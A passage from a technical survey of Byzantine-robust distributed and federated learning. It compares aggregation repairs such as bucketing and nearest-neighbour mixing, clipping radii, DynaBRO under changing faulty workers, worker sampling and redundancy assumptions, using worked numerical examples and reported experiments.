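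In general, bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest vectors by s, but one Byzantine vector contaminates its whole group, so the Byzantine share can rise by a factor of up to s. In the example it can rise from two in ten to two in five. If the two Byzantine workers send 1,000 instead of 1, they usually contaminate two groups, and the median is then the largest of the three clean averages. In 19 out of 35 shuffles the output is 1, and in the rest it is 0.

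The contaminated groups must remain a minority, so s can't exceed n/(2f). When more than a quarter of the workers are Byzantine, even s = 2 is too large, and bucketing cannot help. Karimireddy and colleagues set s to δ_max/δ, rounded down, where δ_max is the largest Byzantine share that the underlying rule can handle. They prove that the expected squared error is then of order δρ² for Krum and the geometric median, where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. This matches the lower bound apart from a constant factor. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median is larger by a factor of d, the number of parameters, but they suspect that this is a weakness of the analysis, since this median often did better than Krum in their experiments.

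With s = 2, bucketing raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy on the imbalanced digits from 80.36 to 95.59 per cent, and the geometric median's from 82.60 to 97.34. Under the mimic attack, the geometric median improved from 78.93 to 91.17 per cent, close to the plain average, while Krum improved only from 37.33 to 53.15.

Karimireddy and colleagues also recorded which workers' vectors Krum selected while a few Byzantine workers trained on wrong labels. Without bucketing, Krum almost always selected a Byzantine worker. With larger buckets, it selected more evenly among all workers.

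### Nearest-neighbour mixing

If the server knew one honest worker, it could average the n − f vectors nearest to that worker's vector and exclude distant outliers. It doesn't know one, so nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues propose, does this for every worker and then applies a robust rule to the results. With the same ten values as before, four of −1 and six of +1, it works as follows:

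1. For each value, the server finds the eight nearest values, counting the value itself.
2. For a worker that sent +1, these are all six values of +1 and two of −1, which average 0.5.
3. For a worker that sent −1, they are all four values of −1 and four of +1, which average 0.
4. The server applies the median to the six values of 0.5 and four of 0, and gets 0.5.

The method is deterministic. The table compares the median with and without the two repairs for three Byzantine messages. The correct answer is 0 in each case.

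| Both Byzantine workers send | Median alone | With bucketing, s = 2 | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 in 20 of 21 shuffles, otherwise 1 | 0.5 |
| 2.9 | 1 | 0 in 16 of 35 shuffles, otherwise 0.95 or 1 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 in 16 of 35 shuffles, otherwise 1 | 0 |

Mixing removes the effect of the value 1,000, because no honest worker has it among its eight nearest values. The most harmful value is just below 3, which is slightly nearer to +1 than −1 is. It therefore replaces a −1 in the average of every worker that sent +1, and mixing then hardly helps.

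With fewer Byzantine workers, the benefit is much larger. In the example with 100 honest workers and one Byzantine worker that sends +1, each worker averages its 100 nearest values. This gives 0.02 for the workers that sent +1 and 0 for the others, so the median falls from 1 to 0.02. Even if the Byzantine worker sends 2.9, the median is only about 0.04.

The guarantee for mixing rests on the following argument:

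1. Take any honest worker. The n − f vectors nearest to its own and the n − f honest vectors differ by at most f vectors on each side, because there are only n vectors in total.
2. A Byzantine vector can replace an honest one among the nearest only if it is at least as close. The server's average for this worker therefore has a squared error of at most 4f/(n − f) times the mean squared distance between this worker's vector and the honest vectors.
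3. Averaged over all honest workers, that mean squared distance is twice the variance of the honest vectors. The mixed vectors therefore have a mean squared distance from the honest average of at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance.
4. If the rule that follows has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

For any rule whose κ stays below a constant, the combined coefficient is therefore of order f/n, the same order as the lower limit.

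Because of the constants, mixing improves the guarantee for Krum or the medians only if fewer than about a tenth of the workers are Byzantine. For n = 10 and f = 2, mixing raises the median's proven coefficient from 7.11 to 16.2, but for n = 100 and f = 1 the coefficient falls from 4.08 to 0.41. The trimmed mean reaches the optimal order without mixing, and its proven coefficient in the second case is much smaller still, at 0.062.

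### Comparing the two repairs

The guarantee for mixing holds in every round, while the one for bucketing holds only on average over random shuffles. In the first example with ten workers, about 480 of 10,000 rounds would get a shuffle that doesn't help. Allouah and colleagues consider such rounds the best opportunities for Byzantine workers to do damage. They also prove that for any shuffle, there are inputs whose variance bucketing doesn't reduce, even without Byzantine workers. But if Byzantine workers must send their vectors before the server shuffles, they can't tell which rounds will be bad. Bucketing also has a smaller mean squared error than mixing in that example, 0.048 against 0.25.

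Bucketing adds almost no computation, since the server only averages each vector into one group, and the aggregation rule then has fewer inputs. Mixing requires the distance between every pair of workers' vectors. For 25 workers that is 300 distances, each calculated over all the model's parameters. The amount of computation therefore grows with the square of the number of workers but only in proportion to the number of parameters. Krum already requires computation of the same order, so mixing adds relatively little to it.

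Allouah and colleagues compared the two repairs on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. They tried five attacks: "a little is enough", a negative multiple of the honest average, flipped signs, wrong labels and mimic. All honest workers used momentum, because a robust rule alone gives no provable protection against attacks that hide in the noise, a point *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) also stresses. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across the five attacks, in per cent. Plain averaging with no attack reached 98.03 per cent.

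| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 36.10 | 70.07 |
| Geometric median | 57.86 | 39.83 | 75.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48 | 42.80 | 75.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45 | 42.80 | 79.04 |

Mixing had the best worst case for every rule, but it wasn't best against every attack. Under the "a little is enough" attack, the geometric median reached 92.01 per cent alone and 81.26 per cent with mixing. Under the sign-flipping attack, the geometric median reached 91.30 per cent with bucketing and 86.33 per cent with mixing. Comparing worst cases is fairer because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best.

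This setting was also difficult for bucketing. With 17 workers and s = 2, bucketing forms nine groups, and four Byzantine workers can contaminate four of them, almost half. The trimmed mean must then discard the four largest and four smallest of the nine values. This leaves only the median, so the last two rows have the same value for bucketing.

The reported accuracies are the highest that each run reached in its 800 rounds. The final models may have been less accurate, and a server without test data couldn't identify the best round.

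The results don't follow the ranking by κ. The trimmed mean has by far the smallest proven coefficient, but without a repair its worst-case accuracy was lower than the geometric median's. Mixing raised that accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, although the theory predicts no improvement for this rule. When four of 17 workers are Byzantine, mixing doesn't improve the proven coefficients of Krum and the medians either. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analysing average cases instead of worst cases might explain the trimmed mean's improvement.

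On CIFAR-10, with two of 17 workers Byzantine and moderately uneven data, both medians with bucketing ended near 10 per cent accuracy under the "a little is enough" attack, no better than guessing. All rules learned much better with mixing. Bucketing and mixing both worked against wrong labels, but mixing was faster. Allouah and colleagues also measured the aggregation error in each round, relative to the standard deviation of the honest momentums, under two of the attacks. This error was consistently lower with mixing and varied less from round to round.

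Stronger attacks may narrow these gains. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* adjusts the strength of two attacks designed for identical data to suit the larger variance of differing data. One is "a little is enough", and the other sends a negative multiple of the honest average. The adjusted attacks often did more damage than attacks designed for differing data, and existing defences could lose much of their accuracy.

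### The cost when nobody attacks

Most training runs probably contain no malicious workers, but protecting against them can still increase the error, as the 2022 lower bound showed. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves that a robust rule's worst-case error when no Byzantine workers are present grows with the number it can tolerate.

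Suppose eight workers send 0 and two send 1. If all ten workers are honest, the correct answer is their average, 0.2. But a rule with a finite κ for f = 2 must return 0, because the two workers that sent 1 might be Byzantine. The squared error is then 0.04, a quarter of the variance of the ten values.

With f ones among n values, the same calculation gives a squared error of f/(n − f) times the variance. For 100 honest workers, this is about 1 per cent of the variance if the rule tolerates one Byzantine worker, 11 per cent if it tolerates ten and 67 per cent if it tolerates 40. The error also affects the trained model. If the workers' losses are parabolas with the same curvature, each with its minimum at that worker's value, training ends at 0 in every run instead of at 0.2.

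Yang and colleagues also prove tight lower bounds on how fast gradient descent with a robust rule can converge when no workers are Byzantine, both for non-convex losses and under the PL condition. These bounds show a similar conflict between robustness and accuracy.

This is consistent with Karimireddy and colleagues' definition of a robust rule, which requires the rule to return the exact average when the Byzantine share δ is zero, because their rules may take δ as an input. Bucketing, for example, can use larger groups as δ falls, until a single group contains all workers and its average is the plain average. A single group gives no protection, so it is safe only when δ is known to be zero. With s = 2 on the imbalanced digits, the geometric median was still 1.4 percentage points less accurate than plain averaging without any attack.

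Setting a lower f reduces the error from differing gradients for the trimmed mean and for nearest-neighbour mixing, but the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median have no such setting. They always tolerate any minority of Byzantine workers and have the correspondingly larger error. For 21 workers and f = 10, the formula f/(n − f) gives a squared error of 10/11 of the variance, which is exactly the median's error when all 21 workers are honest and ten send +1 while eleven send −1.

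## A constant share of Byzantine workers and a changing spread of honest gradients

The trimmed mean and nearest-neighbour mixing take the number of Byzantine workers as a setting, and one value can be used for a whole run. The spread of the honest vectors depends on the current model. In their paper on heterogeneous data, Karimireddy and colleagues point out that this spread keeps changing during training while the Byzantine share δ stays constant. An aggregation rule can therefore take δ as an input, but it has to adapt to the spread without being given it.

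### Rules that adapt to the spread

Karimireddy and colleagues call such a rule an agnostic robust aggregator. Suppose that at most a share δ of the n vectors is Byzantine, and that the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors is at most ρ². For some constant c, and for every δ up to a limit below one half, the rule A must satisfy

E‖A(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄‖² ≤ c·δ·ρ²,

where v̄ is the honest average. The rule may use δ but not ρ². Their 2021 definition had the same inequality but let the rule depend on ρ². (Squared distances between pairs are about twice as large as squared distances from the average, so this ρ² is about twice the spread used in the rest of this section.)

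Rescaling is a simple test for this property. If multiplying all the vectors by 10 also multiplies the rule's output by 10, then a guarantee for ρ = 1 carries over to ρ = 10 with the same settings. The medians, Krum and the trimmed mean pass this test, with or without bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing. The robustness coefficient κ has the same property by definition, since it compares the error with the spread of the vectors in the same round.

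### Choosing a clipping radius

Centred clipping fails the test. It starts from an estimate v, normally the previous round's output, and replaces it with

v + (1/n) · Σ (vᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖vᵢ − v‖).

The radius τ limits how hard any worker can pull. The server may apply this step once or several times per round. Two effects determine the best radius:

- Byzantine workers can move the result by at most δτ in one step.
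- Clipping shortens an honest vector at distance r from v by at most r²/τ. If v is close to the honest average, this shifts the average of the honest vectors by at most about ρ²/τ.

Up to constants, the squared error is therefore at most δ²τ² + ρ⁴/τ². This bound is smallest when the radius is τ = ρ/√δ, where it is of order δρ², as the definition requires. A radius ten times too large or too small makes the bound 50 times as large. The 2021 proof by Karimireddy and colleagues uses a similar radius, enlarged to account for error in the starting estimate.

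Suppose nine honest workers and one Byzantine worker train a model with one parameter. Early in training, six honest workers send 0 and three send 3, so their average is 1. Late in training, these values are a tenth as large, so the average is 0.1. The Byzantine worker always lowers the server's estimate as much as it can. The table shows the estimate after the server repeats the clipping step until the result stops changing.

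| Radius | Early, correct answer 1 | Late, correct answer 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A radius of 2 works early in training but later lets the Byzantine worker reverse the update's direction. A radius of 0.2 is safe late in training but shrinks early updates to 7 per cent of their correct size. The Byzantine worker causes little of this loss, since the nine honest workers alone would settle at 0.1. When the radius is very small, almost every worker has about the same influence whatever its distance, so the result is close to the geometric median and the three workers that send 3 barely affect it.

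In practice, the choice of radius has mattered less than this example suggests. In their 2021 paper, Karimireddy and colleagues tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, without momentum and with one, three or five clipping steps per round. Centred clipping reached good accuracy in every case, and they describe it as very stable. But none of their attacks relies on vectors much longer than those honest workers send, so the experiments don't test the long vectors that a radius of 1,000 lets through. The workers also had identical data.

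In their experiments with differing data, Karimireddy and colleagues used a clipping radius of 10/(1 − β) against every attack, where β is the momentum constant. This gives 100 for β = 0.9 and 1,000 for β = 0.99. This scaling suits momentum that sums past gradients instead of averaging them, because the sums are about 1/(1 − β) times as long. The formula does not adjust to changes during a run. Karimireddy and colleagues still recommend centred clipping for practical use, but suggest the geometric median with bucketing where a good radius is hard to find. They describe a version of centred clipping that sets its own radius as an important open question.

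### How the spread changes during a run

(G, B)-dissimilarity and the noise bound together limit the spread of honest minibatch gradients to

ρ² ≈ σ² + G² + B²·g²,

where g² is the squared length of the gradient of F. Take σ² = 1, G² = 0.5 and B² = 2, and let the rule have κ = 1/3, the lowest conceivable value for two Byzantine workers out of ten. Its squared error can then be as large as ρ²/3. With a step size of 1/L, the loss is sure to fall as long as this error is smaller than g². The table follows the run as the gradient shrinks. Its last column gives the guaranteed fall in the loss as a share of what an exact gradient would guarantee.

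| g² | Spread ρ² | Spread divided by g² | Largest squared error | Guaranteed progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201.5 | 2.0 | 67.2 | 33% |
| 10 | 21.5 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 28% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.83 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 17.0 | 0.57 | none |

From the first row to the last, the spread of the honest vectors falls by a factor of almost 120, but the gradient the server is estimating shrinks even faster, so the spread relative to g² becomes more than eight times as large. Progress is guaranteed only while this relative spread is below 1/κ, which is 3 here.

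In general, the guarantee ends at

g² = κ·(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²),

which is 1.5 in this example. Without minibatch noise it ends at 0.5. If the honest workers also have identical data, the spread is zero and the guarantee never ends. The formula leaves out the noise in the honest average itself, which largely cancels over many rounds.

Worker momentum brings the run close to the noiseless case. If the model moves slowly enough, then with β = 0.9 the noise variance in an honest worker's momentum settles at about 0.05 instead of 1, and the guarantee ends at about 0.55. With β = 0.99 the guarantee ends at about 0.505, and no value of β can bring it below 0.5.

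The term B²g² goes to zero with the gradient, so by itself it leaves no error at the end of the run, but it slows progress from the start. With B² = 2, Byzantine workers can cancel up to two thirds of the guaranteed progress, however large the gradient is. With B² = 3, κB² equals 1 and no progress is guaranteed at any point in the run.

A server using centred clipping would have to keep reducing its radius during such a run. The best radius is proportional to ρ, so it shrinks by a factor of about 11 between the first and last rows. If δ = 0.1 and the server kept its initial radius, Byzantine workers could move the estimate by about 4.5 in one step at the end of the run, when the true gradient has a length of 0.32.

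The loss may keep falling after the guarantee ends if the attacker is weak or its errors partly cancel. A strong attacker may push the model back to a point where the gradient is larger, and from there the loss is again guaranteed to fall. A long run can therefore hover around the threshold without settling.

### The ratio of standard deviation to gradient length

Earlier theory relied on a condition on relative spread. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, call it the variance-to-norm condition. For honest gradients that all come from one distribution, it requires

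(standard deviation of an honest gradient)/(length of the true gradient) ≤ k,

where the constant k depends on the aggregation rule, n and f. If the condition holds, the rule's expected output lies within a fixed angle of less than 90 degrees from the true gradient, so on average the update points downhill.

For a fixed batch size, the condition is easiest to satisfy early in training, when the gradient is large. With σ² = 1, the ratio is 0.1 at g² = 100 and 3.2 at g² = 0.1. Near a stationary point, the true gradient tends to zero while the noise usually does not, so the condition fails for any k. Larger batches only delay this, because each worker needs a batch 100 times as large to keep the ratio constant when the gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size.

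When workers have different data, the condition is harder to meet even at the start. If the standard deviation also includes the differences between workers, the squared ratio in the example is 2 + 1.5/g². The ratio then never falls below √2, however large the gradient is, so a rule with k = 1 would never satisfy the condition.

Guerraoui and colleagues stress that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, though they knew of no other way to prove that a rule has this kind of resilience. The condition for guaranteed progress in the previous example has the same form, with k² in place of 1/κ. The newer theorems allow the condition to fail during the run and count the error after that as part of the error floor.

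Privacy protection can make the ratio much worse. Guerraoui and colleagues consider a server that combines gradients correctly but may try to learn about individual records from them. Each honest worker therefore adds random noise to every coordinate of its gradient before sending it. The total variance of this noise grows with the number of parameters d and doesn't shrink as training progresses.

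Minimum-diameter averaging averages the set of n − f vectors with the smallest maximum distance between any two. For this rule, the condition can guarantee resilience only if the Byzantine share is at most of order b/(√d + b), where b is the batch size and d is the number of model parameters. Ignoring constants, the limit for a model with 100 million parameters is about 1 per cent with batches of 100 and about 50 per cent with batches of 10,000.

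*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) used the same rule in a complete training system. Its analysis assumes identically distributed data and gradients with sufficiently low variance. The system, which also tolerates Byzantine servers, lost about 5 per cent in accuracy compared with ordinary TensorFlow and took about 24 per cent longer to converge. The small loss of accuracy doesn't show how long the variance-to-norm condition held, because a run can still reach good accuracy after the condition has failed.

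### When different workers become Byzantine

The share of Byzantine workers can stay constant while the workers in it change from round to round, and a server can then lose the benefit of memory. In the earlier example with 100 workers, the server could identify the 24 Byzantine workers because they sent the rare value too often. If a new random group of 24 is Byzantine in each round, every worker sends it about four times in 100 rounds, as in the honest case. Karimireddy and colleagues note that their lower bound for methods without memory then applies to all algorithms, so the error floor from noise returns even with identical data.

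Changes of this kind can happen without malice. A machine may fail intermittently, and a software update may introduce a fault or remove one. A worker with some mislabelled records may be faulty only in the rounds when it draws them.

Worker momentum can do harm here, because a worker's momentum may still contain old false gradients after the worker becomes honest again. Suppose that five of 25 workers are Byzantine at any time and that five new ones take over every 20 rounds. After 60 rounds, 15 former Byzantine workers and five current ones have corrupted momentums, which makes 20 of 25. With β = 0.99, a false gradient keeps 67 per cent of its original weight after 40 rounds and 55 per cent after 60. A robust rule therefore receives mostly corrupted momentums, although 80 per cent of the workers are following the protocol.

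*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) constructs an attack on momentum that needs the set of Byzantine workers to change in only about √T of T rounds. It also proposes DynaBRO, a method that depends far less on past rounds. The table compares the length of history that several methods use, omitting constant factors.

| Method | Length of history | For T = 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering for convex losses (Alistarh and colleagues) | T | 1,000,000 |
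| SafeguardSGD | T^(5/8) | about 5,600 |
| Worker momentum | √T | 1,000 |
| DynaBRO | log T, on average | about 20 |

SafeguardSGD can cope with changes that happen between its windows, but an attacker has no reason to wait for the end of a window.

DynaBRO replaces the history with extra gradients computed at the current model. It uses multi-level Monte Carlo estimation, which combines cheap and expensive estimates at random. A round works as follows:

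1. The server draws a whole number J, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛, and so on.
2. Each honest worker computes 2ᴶ minibatch gradients at the current model.
3. For each worker, the server forms three averages, one over a single gradient, one over 2ᴶ⁻¹ gradients and one over all 2ᴶ. It applies a robust rule to each set of averages and gets ĝ₀, ĝ_(J−1) and ĝ_J.
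4. The server updates the model with ĝ₀ + 2ᴶ·(ĝ_J − ĝ_(J−1)). If 2ᴶ exceeds T, it uses only ĝ₀.

The factor 2ᴶ exactly cancels the probability of drawing J. For T = 8, the expected update is

ĝ₀ + (ĝ₁ − ĝ₀) + (ĝ₂ − ĝ₁) + (ĝ₃ − ĝ₂) = ĝ₃,

the estimate from the largest batch. On average, the update is therefore as accurate as if every worker had computed between T/2 and T gradients in that round. The average cost is only about 30 gradients per round for a million rounds. The price is more random variation from round to round, which largely cancels over time.

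Each update uses only gradients from its own round, so workers can switch between honest and Byzantine roles from one round to the next without doing damage, however often this happens. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which assumes that each worker contributes one minibatch gradient per round. In DynaBRO, a worker keeps its role while it computes many gradients, occasionally hundreds of thousands, so the server can average out that worker's noise before roles change.

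A worker that turns Byzantine partway through a round can do more harm, because it may corrupt some of its gradients and step 4 multiplies the resulting difference by 2ᴶ. DynaBRO therefore compares ĝ_J with ĝ_(J−1). When workers keep their roles, the two differ by an amount of order V/√(2ᴶ), where V is the greatest possible distance between an honest minibatch gradient and the true gradient. If the difference is much larger, the server discards it and uses ĝ₀.

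With this filter, the average squared gradient is at most of order

V·√(γ/T) + V²·γ·(T_d/T),

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on F. Here γ = 2κ + 1/n, and T_d is the number of rounds during which identities change. The guarantee matches the one for fixed identities as long as T_d is at most about √(T/γ). For a million rounds and γ = 0.1, that is about 3,200 rounds, or 0.3 per cent of the run. If identities change during a fixed share of all rounds, the last term no longer shrinks with T and becomes an error floor.

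The experiments compare methods that compute the same total number of gradients. On MNIST, the server used the trimmed mean, and eight of 17 workers sent gradients with flipped signs. A new random group of eight replaced them every K rounds. Momentum with β = 0.99, which averages over about 100 rounds, failed at K = 100. Momentum with β = 0.9 still did well at K = 20, and DynaBRO gave stable results for every K down to 5.

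The results were less one-sided in a test on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, where each worker turned Byzantine at random for a fixed number of rounds and up to 18 could be Byzantine at once. When about 9 per cent of workers were Byzantine on average, momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO. DynaBRO did much better in two settings where about a third were Byzantine on average and some rounds had a Byzantine majority. All these experiments left out the filter, so they don't test the part of the method that handles changes within a round.

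DynaBRO also assumes identical data and noise that never exceeds V. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* leaves differing data to future work because applying the method directly gives weak bounds. With identical data, averaging over more gradients brings the honest vectors closer together, so ĝ_J and ĝ_(J−1) are close. With differing data, both can be wrong by up to √κ·G however large the batch is, and Byzantine workers can push them in opposite directions. For κ = 1/3, G = 1 and J = 10, the difference can reach 1.15, and multiplying it by 2¹⁰ gives about 1,180. The filter would reject such a difference, leaving the server with ĝ₀, which has the full error from noise and heterogeneity.

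### Sampling workers

In federated learning, usually only some of the workers take part in each round, so the Byzantine share varies from round to round even if the same workers are Byzantine throughout. The table gives the expected number of rounds, out of 10,000, in which at least half of the sampled workers are Byzantine, for random samples from a very large pool.

| Byzantine share of the pool | 10 workers per round | 20 workers per round | 50 workers per round |
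|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 0.07 | practically 0 |
| 20% | 328 | 26 | 0.02 |

No aggregation rule gives any guarantee in such a round, and one arbitrarily large update could ruin the model. Sampling more workers quickly solves the problem. If the server can only sample a few workers, it must limit the damage from a bad round in another way.

Sampling also weakens momentum. If each worker takes part in one round out of 100, a momentum that averages over its last 100 gradients goes back about 10,000 rounds, and most of those gradients were computed on much older models. Differing data also add variance to the honest workers' average, because each sample contains different honest workers. With G² = 0.5 and ten honest workers per sample, this extra variance is about 0.05. This part of the effect of heterogeneity does cancel over many rounds, since each round draws a new sample.

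Data and Diggavi gave the first convergence results for Byzantine training with sampled workers, but their bounds contain a noise term that never shrinks, which is unnecessary when the workers' data are identical. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, a thesis from June 2026, proves that a method can tolerate Byzantine workers while sampling participants if it clips gradient differences.

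Clipping differences works because smoothness limits how much an honest worker's full gradient can change in one step. If the model moves by 0.01 and every honest loss is smooth with L = 1, no honest gradient changes by more than 0.01. The server can keep an estimate of the gradient, collect the changes reported by the sampled workers, and shorten any that are longer than 0.01. Even if every sampled worker is Byzantine, the estimate then shifts by at most 0.01. Such errors could still add up, so the server must occasionally make a fresh estimate with enough workers to ensure an honest majority. Unlike the radius in centred clipping, this limit follows from the length of the server's last step and needs no estimate of the spread.

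### Misjudging the Byzantine share

A server has to choose f without knowing how many workers are Byzantine, and if f is too low, Byzantine workers can make the error arbitrarily large. Suppose eight honest workers send 1 and two Byzantine workers send −1,000. A trimmed mean with f = 2 returns 1. With f = 1, it discards one value of −1,000 and one value of 1, and the average of the remaining eight values is about −124.

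Bucketing has a similar weakness, because the group size depends on δ. With 100 workers, four of them Byzantine, taking the median over groups of ten is safe, since at most four of the ten groups can contain a Byzantine vector. If ten workers are Byzantine, only about 3.3 random groups of ten on average contain no Byzantine worker, and the median usually fails, though smaller groups would have worked.

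Setting f too high does limited damage in a single round, but it can still remove the server's guarantee. Suppose five of 100 workers are Byzantine, and the server sets the trimmed mean to f = 20 to be safe. The proven κ rises from 0.35 at f = 5 to 2.67 at f = 20. If B² = 2, the guarantee requires κ below ½, so the server has no guarantee at f = 20. With f = 5 and the values of σ² and G² from the earlier timeline, progress would be guaranteed down to g² = 1.8.

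The step size is less sensitive to δ. In the theorem on worker momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues choose a step size roughly proportional to 1/√(1/n + δ), so overestimating δ by a factor of four at most halves the step size.

One version of DynaBRO works without knowing δ. It sets the step size from the lengths of past updates. To aggregate, the server looks for a vector that has more than half of all vectors within a distance θ/2. It then averages all vectors within θ of that one, or returns zero if no such vector exists. With fixed identities, the Byzantine workers' contribution to the error bound is proportional to δ instead of √δ, which is optimal under the bounded-noise assumption. But the method withstands fewer rounds with identity changes, about √(T·(32δ² + 1/n)). For a million rounds, 100 workers and δ = 0.1, that is about 570. The same formula for the version that uses δ gives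 about 2,200 if κ = 0.1.

This aggregation method doesn't need δ, but choosing θ requires the noise limit V, so the method isn't agnostic in Karimireddy and colleagues' sense. If workers' data differ, θ would also have to cover the differences between workers, which change with the gradient when B is positive. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* mentions no optimal rule that needs neither δ nor V, and leaves open whether adapting to an unknown δ necessarily makes a method more vulnerable to identity changes.

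## Extra assumptions that shrink or remove the error

The error floor exists because the server can receive the same messages in two scenarios that call for different models. An extra assumption helps if it rules out one of the scenarios, brings their minima closer together, or lets the server tell the scenarios apart.

In the running example, workers 1 and 2 of ten send x − z and the other eight send x. The honest loss is smallest at z/4 if workers 9 and 10 are Byzantine, and at 0 if workers 1 and 2 are.

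### Models that fit every honest worker's data

Suppose a single model minimises every honest worker's loss. All honest gradients are then zero at that model, as (G, B)-dissimilarity with G = 0 requires at any minimum of the average honest loss. This assumption rules out the first world unless z = 0, because at the minimum there, x = z/4, worker 1 has gradient −3z/4 and worker 3 has gradient z/4.

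With G = 0 and exact gradients, only the B term contributes to the error. If κB² is below 1, this term slows training but leaves no lasting error. For κ = 1/3, B² = 2 and a PL loss with L/μ = 10, the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks by at least 3.3 per cent per round, instead of 10 per cent without an attack. At these rates, halving the gap takes about 20 rounds instead of 7.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove the corresponding result for minibatch gradients with worker momentum. The average squared gradient falls to zero at the same rate as with identical data, apart from a factor of 1/(1 − 60cδB²), where c is the constant of the aggregation rule. The proof requires 60cδB² to be below 1, so for c = 1 and a Byzantine share δ of 10 per cent it covers only B² below 1/6, although the general lower bound would allow any B² below 8.

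They argue that models with enough parameters to fit all the training data satisfy the assumption, and that deep learning models typically have enough. That is plausible for an image classifier trained until it labels every training image correctly. The assumption fails if two hospitals label the same scan differently, since no model can fit both labels. A penalty on large parameters can also break it, because the best model then gives up some fit to keep the parameters small. The assumption is also doubtful for large language models. The 72-billion-parameter model from the first section was trained on about 15 tokens per parameter, and no model can predict every next token with certainty, because the same opening words can continue in many ways.

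The limit on the Byzantine share still applies when honest workers share a minimiser. In the earlier hospital example, where only a few hospitals used the treatment, the honest workers shared a minimiser in both worlds, but the server couldn't tell whether that minimiser was z or 0.

The guarantee also covers only the training loss. A large model usually has many minimisers that fit the honest data equally well, but some may work much worse on new patients, and Byzantine workers may influence which one training reaches.

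### Redundant data

The hospital example fails because too few honest workers have any data on the treatment. Gupta and Vaidya showed in 2020 that the server can recover the exact minimum if and only if the losses satisfy 2f-redundancy. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) defines this to mean that the total loss of any n − f workers has the same minimisers as the total loss of any n − 2f or more of those workers.

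Suppose five sensors, at most one of them Byzantine, locate an object at the unknown position (u, v) = (2, 1). They measure u, v, u + v, u − v and u + 2v, so honest readings would be 2, 1, 3, 1 and 4. Any three of these readings determine the position. If the fifth sensor reports 7, the server looks for four readings consistent with one position. The first four are consistent with (2, 1). Any four that include the false reading also include three honest ones, which fix the position at (2, 1), so the false reading doesn't fit.

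If three sensors instead measure u and two measure v, redundancy fails. When the two readings of v are 1 and 6, the server finds two groups of four sensors that agree, one on (2, 1) and the other on (2, 6). Redundancy is stated for groups of n − 2f workers because a group of n − f may contain f Byzantine ones, and the remaining n − 2f must then determine the answer by themselves.

For differentiable losses, redundancy implies that all honest workers share a minimiser. If removing one worker from a group leaves the minimiser unchanged, that worker's gradient must be zero at that minimiser. Redundancy also rules out large groups of workers whose data contain no information about some parameter.

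Liu and colleagues also define an approximate version, (2f, ε)-redundancy, in which the minimisers of the larger and smaller groups may lie up to ε apart. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε without it. Their proof uses a stronger attack than copying ordinary workers. In the running example, the minimum is at 0 for workers 3 to 8 and at z/4 for workers 1 to 8. If workers 9 and 10 send x + z, the minimum for workers 3 to 10 is at −z/4. The server cannot determine which group of eight is honest, and any answer is at least z/4 from one of the two groups' minima. For z = 4, the squared gradient is at least 1 in one of these worlds, compared with 0.25 for the earlier pair, which also has G² = 3.

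Conversely, (2f, ε)-redundancy is enough to guarantee an error of at most 2ε:

1. Every worker sends its whole loss function to the server.
2. For each group of n − f workers, the server computes a minimiser and its largest distance to the minimisers of any n − 2f workers within the group.
3. The server returns the minimiser of the group for which this largest distance is smallest. The distance is at most ε, because the honest group achieves that.
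4. The chosen group shares at least n − 2f workers with the honest group. Both groups' minimisers are within ε of a minimiser for these shared workers, and therefore within 2ε of each other.

With 100 workers and f = 10, there are about 17 trillion groups to examine, so Liu and colleagues don't propose the method for practical use. They also analyse gradient descent in which the server drops the f longest gradients in each round and adds up the rest. Under exact redundancy and strong convexity, this converges to the exact minimum if f/n < 1/(1 + 2L/μ), where L here is the smoothness constant of every honest loss. The limit is one third when L = μ but less than 5 per cent when L = 10μ.

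Authors disagree about how common redundancy is. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) reports the view that it arises naturally in distributed sensing and learning. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that it holds trivially when all workers draw from the same distribution and can also hold when their data differ. Liu and colleagues consider exact redundancy realistic only without noise, and think exact recovery is extremely difficult, if not impossible, in practical distributed learning. Their caution seems right for hospitals, because even two random samples from the same population have slightly different minimisers, and a rare disease may appear at only one site. An organisation that owns all the data can create redundancy by storing each record on several machines, but hospitals that keep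 their records on site can't.

### A limit for every honest worker

The uniform bound G² limits the average squared deviation, so a few honest workers may deviate much more than the rest. Suppose one of 100 workers is Byzantine and G = 1. In the two-world argument, one honest worker can then have a gradient about 10 away from everyone else's. This moves the honest average by about 0.1, which gives the earlier lower bound of 0.0026.

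A stricter assumption limits every honest worker separately:

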